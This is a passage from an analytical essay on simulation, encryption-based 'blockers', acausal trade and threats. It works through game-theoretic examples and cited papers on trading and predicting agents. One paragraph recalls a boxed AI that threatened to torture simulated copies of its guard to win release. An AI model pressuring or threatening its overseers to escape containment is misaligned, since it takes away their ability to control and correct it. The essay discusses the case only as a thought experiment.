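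Suppose two people inside the simulation send each other bits on single photons, each prepared in one of two ways, and the host measures one photon in a hundred without knowing how the sender prepared it. He uses the wrong measurement half the time, and each wrong measurement gives the receiver an even chance of reading the wrong bit, so about 0.25% of the bits arrive wrong. If the equipment added no errors of its own, comparing 1,200 bits would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one error.

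People who found such noise would first suspect their equipment or an ordinary spy. If the noise appeared everywhere, however well they isolated the experiment, they would have to conclude that they had misunderstood physics or that someone outside their universe was watching them.

A careful host can avoid leaving this noise. Human thought seems to depend on ordinary information that many particles store redundantly. Quantum superpositions in the brain last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while the fastest events in neurons take more than 10⁻⁷ seconds. The host can therefore reconstruct people's thoughts from a tiny fraction of the available information without disturbing anything they would notice. Once he knows who is planning a quantum experiment, he can leave that experiment alone.

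The people inside a simulation might try to hide by building an encrypted quantum computer and moving their minds into it. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard describe a general attack that defeats this. In the host's machine, everything the simulated computer does is information passing along wires between circuits. The host pauses the simulation just before the information enters the encryption circuit and connects the wires to his own circuit, which doesn't encrypt anything. He can also feed keys and data of his choice into the original circuit, so that the equipment seems to work normally. People who thought they had escaped into an encrypted world might instead be in another simulation that he controls, with no way to tell.

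The attack also lets Frank read a simulation run by people inside his own, even if they encrypt it to keep him out.

### When rerouting fails

The attack requires a wire that carries the information before anyone has encrypted it. If Bob encrypts Alice on his own computer and then sends her to Frank, Frank's machine has no such wire. Frank can connect his wires to any circuit and will only get numbers like 712. Belfort's users likewise encrypt their data on their own devices before sending it, according to De Poorter. The preview of Bel-0 doesn't yet keep that data secret, because all its users share one key and Belfort has published the seed that generates it. But testers have already run the model with their own keys.

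Bob still has to trust whatever does the encrypting. Belfort warns that the software on the user's device sees the prompt before encryption and holds the key. If Frank wrote that software, he could have it send him both. For the signed counter to work, Frank mustn't be able to invent a device and know its secret key, so Alice should accept only devices approved by a manufacturer he doesn't control. Under these conditions, Christiano's scheme can protect Alice even though Frank owns the computer she runs on.

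None of this helps if Frank also runs Bob's universe. He can read the key as Bob makes it, or replace Alice before Bob encrypts her. The manufacturer of the trusted devices is also inside his machine. Encryption can protect a simulated person from a host in the same world as whoever encrypted them, but it can't protect either of them from a host who was already running that world.

It might help if Frank took control of Bob's universe only after Bob had destroyed the key and every unencrypted copy of Alice. Frank would then have to break the encryption or recover an earlier state of the universe. He could restore a snapshot from before the encryption if the previous host had kept one. In a deterministic universe, he could also recompute the key, as Carol could.

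Carol may not need the key. If she reruns Bob's history, she hosts a copy of Bob and can take Alice from him before he encrypts her, even if the copy would choose a different random key from the original.

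## How blocking changes the incentives to simulate and to trade

Suppose Bob has a blocker that keeps Carol from simulating Alice's town. Then only Bob influences what Alice chooses. But he has to spend resources on the blocker, and traders in other worlds may find him harder to predict.

No published model covers this choice, so the sums here are only an illustration. Let V be the value to Bob of sole control, s his control share if he leaves the town open, c the cost of the blocker, and g the gains from trade that he loses by becoming unpredictable. Blocking leaves him with V − c − g and sharing leaves him with sV, so he should block if

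(1 − s)V > c + g.

If V is 100, s is 0.5 and c is 5, blocking pays as long as g is below 45.

This formula assumes that Bob and Carol would otherwise share peacefully. They might instead compete for Alice by running more and more copies, as in the Tullock contest. With a prize of 100, this would leave each of them with 25. The table compares the three options for the same prize.

| Simulators, including Bob | Fight for control | Agree to share | Block |
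|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 25 | 50 | 95 − g |
| **10** | 1 | 10 | 95 − g |

With one rival, blocking beats fighting if g is below 70, but it beats an agreement that holds only if g is below 45. The agreement might fail, since neither side can catch the other cheating. If Bob thinks the agreement has a 60% chance of holding and expects a fight otherwise, the agreement is worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40 to him, and he should block if g is below 55.

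A better agreement would have Bob and Carol leave each other's towns alone. Each would then have sole control of one town without having to use a blocker. That might work if each town copies a place in its simulator's own world. If Bob and Carol both invented the same town, they have no obvious way to decide whose it is.

A simulator with mixed aims gets only 10 of the 100 from influence. Sole control would give it just 5 more than an equal share, which is the same amount it loses by using the blocker.

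### Hiding a state without hiding a policy

How much trade Bob loses depends on what his partner needs to know. In the earlier bargain, Bob gives 3 units and receives 2. Alice now lives in his town, so his partner in this version is Erin, who lives in a third universe. Erin has to predict whether Bob will give, but she doesn't need to know whether it is snowing in the town.

According to LessWrong's reference article, knowing with some probability that a partner is a powerful optimiser, what it values, and that it can use resources can be enough for acausal trade. Similarly, anyone who knows that programmers trained a chess program only to win can predict, without examining its code, that it won't lose on purpose for money. So g is zero for many blockers.

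Bob does lose trade if Erin wants to trade with the people in the town and the secret key affects their decisions as well as their weather.

Bob may also lose trade if he offers Erin something inside the town. Suppose he promises to build a library there because Erin values libraries. She can predict that he will build it, but not whether the townspeople will burn it down. Bob can avoid this problem by building the library somewhere else.

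Blocking can matter more to traders who reason causally. If Alice knows that Bob can't run her state, she no longer has a causal reason to give him anything. Traders who reason evidentially can still trade without simulations, as a comment on *Acausal normalcy* notes.

A blocker aimed at Carol doesn't stop Bob from reading the town himself, so he can also still sell information about it in his own universe. *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* predicts that simulators will sell such information.

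Erin still has to find out Bob's policy, and Bob can't send her proof of it from another universe. If they lived in the same universe, he could show her the program that makes his decisions or give her a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

However, Erin can learn a lot by sampling. Suppose Bob's key is random and too long for her to guess. She runs 300 versions of Bob, each with a key she made up. If every version gives his units away, she can be 95% confident that Bob would keep them under fewer than 1% of keys. She can then predict his policy even though his actual state stays hidden and she has almost certainly never run it. This works only if she knows enough about Bob to build the samples.

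The method fails if the key affects what Bob decides. Cooper and colleagues face a similar problem with programs that have private random numbers. No general method can determine whether a program's output depends on those numbers, so some of their programs check only whether the other program reads its private numbers while choosing a move. If it does, they receive a special symbol in place of the move and can punish it. The other program may still pass its numbers on without reading them. Bob could follow the same rule by keeping the town's key away from the part of his mind that decides about trades. Erin would have to work out from his design that he had done this.

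If the blocker does make Bob harder to predict, his gain from the bargain may shrink slightly at first and then disappear all at once. Suppose Erin gives her 2 units whenever she predicts that he will give, and her prediction is correct with probability a whatever he does. Bob then expects 2 + 2a if he gives and 5.16 − 2a if he keeps, so he should give if a is above 79%. If the blocker lowers her accuracy from 95% to 85%, his expected payoff falls only from 3.9 to 3.7. Below 79%, he no longer has a reason to give, so the bargain fails and he gets 3.16, the same as without it.

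### Simulating a robot that acts at random

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where one player can learn the other's policy but not the random choices made under it. In its example, Bob sends a robot to do business with Alice, an investor, who can pay a fixed price to analyse the robot before she decides.

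In the earlier game between the customer and Bobble, such an analysis showed exactly what the AI would do, but here it shows only the odds. Suppose a robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Alice would win every time if she could foresee its exact move, but knowing the odds gives her no advantage.

The robot asks Alice to lend Bob $100,000. She can also trust it only partially, by secretly registering her business in a place with higher taxes and safer banks. The robot cannot tell whether she has done this. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars.

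| Payoffs (Alice, Bob) | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Full trust** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Partial trust** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Walk away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose at first that partial trust isn't available and that the analysis costs $2,000. Bob could send a robot that always cooperates, but he would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would see the odds and still trust it. He can keep lowering the rate to about 83%, where trusting the robot gains her nothing on average. She then can't earn back the $2,000, so she doesn't pay for the analysis. If she doesn't look, Bob may as well send a robot that always defects. She foresees this and walks away, just as she would if she had no way to analyse the robot.

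The option of partial trust makes the deal workable again. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice prefers partial trust to full trust, and Bob's average gain drops from about $29,000 to $12,000. So Bob has a reason to lower the rate no further than 88%, where Alice still makes a profit.

In the resulting equilibrium with these payoffs, Bob usually sends the 88% robot but sends one that always defects 8% of the time. Alice pays for the analysis 31% of the time and otherwise partially trusts the robot without analyzing it. On average, she gains about $3,400 and he gains about $17,200.

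The defector becomes more common as the analysis gets more expensive, and Alice does better to walk away if it costs more than about $4,760. Bob's average gain stays at $17,200 until the price reaches that level, then falls to zero. He could therefore lose the whole deal if a blocker hides the robot's design as well as its random choices. Kovařík and colleagues point out that Bob might make the robot easier to analyse when he wants Alice's trust, and harder when they are enemies.

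Learning the odds through simulation doesn't always make both sides better off. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it never does in games where the robot sees Alice's move before it acts. They also prove that determining whether it helps in a given game is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, so there is probably no quick test that works for all games.

Sometimes, though, both sides do better because the simulator learns less. The partner in the earlier start-up example refused to join because the founder could simulate him and learn his password. If the founder can learn only how the partner picks passwords, a randomly chosen password stays secret and the partner can safely join. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which both players gain if the simulator sees the probabilities of the other player's moves, but not if it sees the exact move.

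This supports the idea that Bob can hide his town's key and still trade. But the investor can examine the robot itself, while Erin has to deduce what kind of robot Bob would build. If she deduces wrongly, she will analyze the wrong robot.

### Protection against threats

Bob might give up some trade to be safe from threats. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) observes that a threat is useless if it can't reach its target, as when a child is crying too loudly to hear a parent's warning.

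Secrecy about the target's response can have the same effect. When everyone must vote in secret, voters can't prove how they voted, so nobody gains by threatening them or buying their votes. Similarly, if nobody can predict what Bob would do, nobody can make a punishment depend on his refusal or a reward on his cooperation.

Partial secrecy may be worse for Bob than either full secrecy or none. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats work, describes two people with $10,000 each. One can press a button that destroys all of the other's money but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. Suppose Carol has the button and Bob is her target. They live in separate universes, so the dollars stand for things that each can make or destroy in their own world and that the other values. Carol has to predict whether Bob will pay.

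Suppose Carol's prediction is correct with probability a, and she presses the button whenever she predicts that Bob will refuse. Bob keeps $9,000 with probability a if he pays, and $10,000 with probability 1 − a if he refuses, so paying is better if a is above 10/19, or about 53%. A threat can work even when predictions are poor if it demands little compared with what the victim could lose. The bargain with Erin needed an accuracy of 79%, so if a blocker lowered everyone's accuracy to 70%, Bob would lose that trade and still have a reason to give in to Carol.

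Full secrecy protects Bob only if Carol knows about it. Schelling warns that someone who wrongly believes a threat can get through may make it and then have to carry it out, which harms both sides. Soldiers facing a mob should therefore avoid people's eyes and show no reaction to jeers, so the mob can see that no message is getting through. Bob can't show Carol anything, so she has to deduce that she can't predict him.

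Bob could instead leave his policy visible and refuse to pay. If Carol can predict that he will never give in, she would gain nothing from the threat and might lose $500. Staying visible also lets Bob keep trading with Erin. But refusal works only if he can stick to it, and Carol may have committed to her threat as well. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds it unclear whether better prediction on both sides favours the threatener or the target. The essay also mentions an argument that the worse predictor has an advantage, because the better predictor can see the other's commitment and has to adapt to it. If that is right, a target that won't give in should want others to see its policy, while one that would give in has more reason to hide it.

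Ideally, Bob would be open to Erin and closed to Carol. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows what agents could achieve with this ability. In one of its examples, two countries dispute a territory. The second country may have a strong army, but it also has a weak point that the first could attack. Inspectors sent to confirm the army's strength would also discover the weak point, so the second country refuses to let them in. If the first country thinks the second's army is probably weak, the two go to war when that army is in fact strong.

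DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that reveals a player's private information only to players who have submitted the right device of their own. A player whose device would misuse the information learns nothing. With such devices, players can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

Bob can't use this solution across universes. He doesn't send information to anyone, so he can't choose who receives it. If Carol has the same knowledge and computing power as Erin, she can deduce whatever Erin can.

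The people inside a simulation have their own reasons to want a blocker. The boxed AI that threatened to torture copies of its guard had to be able to run those copies. If the guard's state depended on a key that the AI couldn't learn and the guard could recognise, the guard could safely ignore the threat. But the same blocker would also stop simulators who offer rewards, such as humanity's descendants in Matolcsi's proposal. An AI that knew nobody else could run its state would know it was real, so the proposed reward would give it no reason to be merciful.

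### Four possible situations

Who controls what depends on how many simulators can block, which the earlier findings leave open.

| Blocking is | Who owns a state | Who shares control | Who trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impossible** | Nobody | Everyone who runs it | Agents with predictable policies |
| **Cheap for all** | Simulators, for states they invent | Simulators who copy real places | Agents who hide states but not policies |
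| **Available to some** | Those whose blockers stop every rival | Everyone else | Open agents, and blockers whose policies others can predict |
| **Of unknown feasibility** | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell | Agents willing to act on estimates |

If blocking is impossible, Bob and Carol can only fight or agree. They can study each other closely, which makes an agreement easier to reach. But they can't protect secrets such as passwords, which may rule out other deals. An agent that pays for a blocker wastes its money, but others have no reason to punish it.

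If everyone can block easily, partners learn little from Bob hiding his town. He and Carol can each own a town they invented. Separate ownership helps both of them if each cares only about their own Alices. But if Bob wants every Alice to open her letter, two separately owned towns are no better for him than one shared choice, because he still controls only his half.

Hiding a policy is more suspicious. DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss a standard result called unraveling. When people can prove private facts about themselves, those with the most favorable facts reveal them. Others then think worse of anyone who stays silent, so those with the next most favorable facts reveal theirs, until nearly everyone has. Bob can't announce a policy across universes, but he can adopt one that is easy to deduce. Suppose half of all traders are reliable. If the unreliable half always hide their policies and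 the reliable half hide theirs only 10% of the time, only one in 11 traders with hidden policies is reliable, and Erin should avoid that whole group.

Unraveling can fail when agents lose something by revealing information or when nobody knows who is able to reveal it. This could easily happen if only some agents can block, because Erin may not know whether Bob is hiding or is too complicated to predict. If 80% of reliable traders are opaque for innocent reasons, 44% of opaque traders are reliable. That is still too few for the bargain with Erin, but it might be enough for a trade with larger gains.

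A blocker that stops only weaker rivals may not be worth buying. In the earlier case, Bob, Carol and Dan had control shares of 10%, 30% and 60%. If Bob keeps out Carol but not Dan, his share rises only to about 14.3%. With V at 100, the increase is worth about 4.3 to him, less than the 5 that the blocker costs. Keeping out Dan but not Carol would raise Bob's share to 25%, but Dan, who runs more copies, may also have more computing power to break the blocker.

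Agents who can't block might refuse to trade with those who do. *Acausal normalcy* suggests that civilisations could use such embargoes to support the norms they favour. Suppose Bob gains 45 from blocking and has 100 trading partners, each worth 0.6 to him. An embargo would outweigh that gain once more than 75 of them joined it.

They might not want to. Critch includes digital firewalls among his examples of boundaries that others should respect, and a blocker is much like a firewall. The partners might therefore prefer to shun simulators who run other people's states without permission. But Alice herself would presumably have to give permission to be run, so a norm that protected Bob's town from Carol might also forbid Bob to run the town.

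If blockers stop trading altogether, the remaining traders have fewer partners and so less to gain. Suppose each of 100 traders gives 1 unit to each of the others, for a total of 9,900 units. If half of them withdraw and the rest follow the same rule, the total falls to 2,450, about a quarter of what it was.

Bob might hope to hide and still receive gifts, since nobody in another universe knows that he in particular has a blocker. The LessWrong post *Acausal trade: being unusual* considers a similar loophole. Suppose a community gives one member power over its resources, and that member, by coincidence, reasons differently from everyone else. That member can ignore acausal trade without changing how distant agents treat the community, because those agents couldn't have predicted the coincidence. But the community can't plan to exploit this, because distant agents could predict a planned exception.

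The same reply works against Bob. If he blocks because it is profitable, distant traders can predict that agents in his position will block, and they can reduce their gifts to all of them. An unusual agent avoids this, but it also gains less from trade because partners can't anticipate what it wants or would do.

Bob is in the last of the four situations, because he can't find out which rivals exist or what their computers can do. Let p be the chance that his blocker works, and suppose that V is 100, s is 0.5, c is 5 and g is 20. If the blocker fails against everyone, it hides nothing from Erin either, so he keeps his trade with her. He should block if p × (50 − 20) exceeds 5, or p is above one in six. If other traders shun everyone who tries to block, he loses the 20 whether or not the blocker works, so he should block only if p is above one half.

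### Do observers live in places that are hard to capture?

The comment on Clément L's post suggests observers might typically live in protected places. Simulators who value sole control may indeed run more of the states they can protect.

The earlier estimate, in which one simulator in ten protected everything it ran, put 10% of observers in protected states. That estimate favored the suggestion by assuming that all simulators ran equally many observers. A successful blocker prevents copies, so each protected state should have fewer copies than an open one. Suppose half of all towns are protected, half are open, and all are the same size. If one simulator runs each protected town, ten run each open town, and every run counts equally, then one observer in 11, or about 9%, lives in a protected town.

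Protected towns would have to outnumber open ones ten to one to hold half of all observers. Only simulators who care mainly about influence would have a reason to build that many.

Simulators who also encrypt their towns, to keep out whoever owns the computers, can run even fewer people. Suppose encryption makes a town run 100,000 times slower, and all simulators have equal computing power. Even if 90% of simulators encrypted everything, only about one observer in 11,000 would live in an encrypted town.

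Other theories of measure are more favorable to the suggestion. If identical experiences count only once, the nine extra copies of each open town don't matter, and half of all observers are in protected towns. Weighting by description length doesn't necessarily count against protected towns either. A random 20-bit key reduces the weight of any particular town by a factor of about a million, but there are also about a million possible keys, so the total weight of the people who see one key or another stays the same. If the universe is deterministic and its laws already fix the key, the key adds nothing to the description.

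Observers could also look for evidence of protection in their own world. Our world seems hard to predict in detail, and small events often depend on large systems such as the weather. But ordinary physics produces such dependence without anyone intending it. Suppose every protected world looks at least this hard to predict, and so do half of the open ones. Observing this difficulty then doubles the odds of being in a protected world from 1:10 to 1:5, which raises the probability from 9% to about 17%.

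The suggestion is more plausible for civilisations that have protected themselves. They would know they had tried to block simulation, and they might hold the key that distinguishes their world from a simulator's guesses. Such a civilisation could give less weight to rewards and threats from distant simulators, but not to those from a host already running its world.
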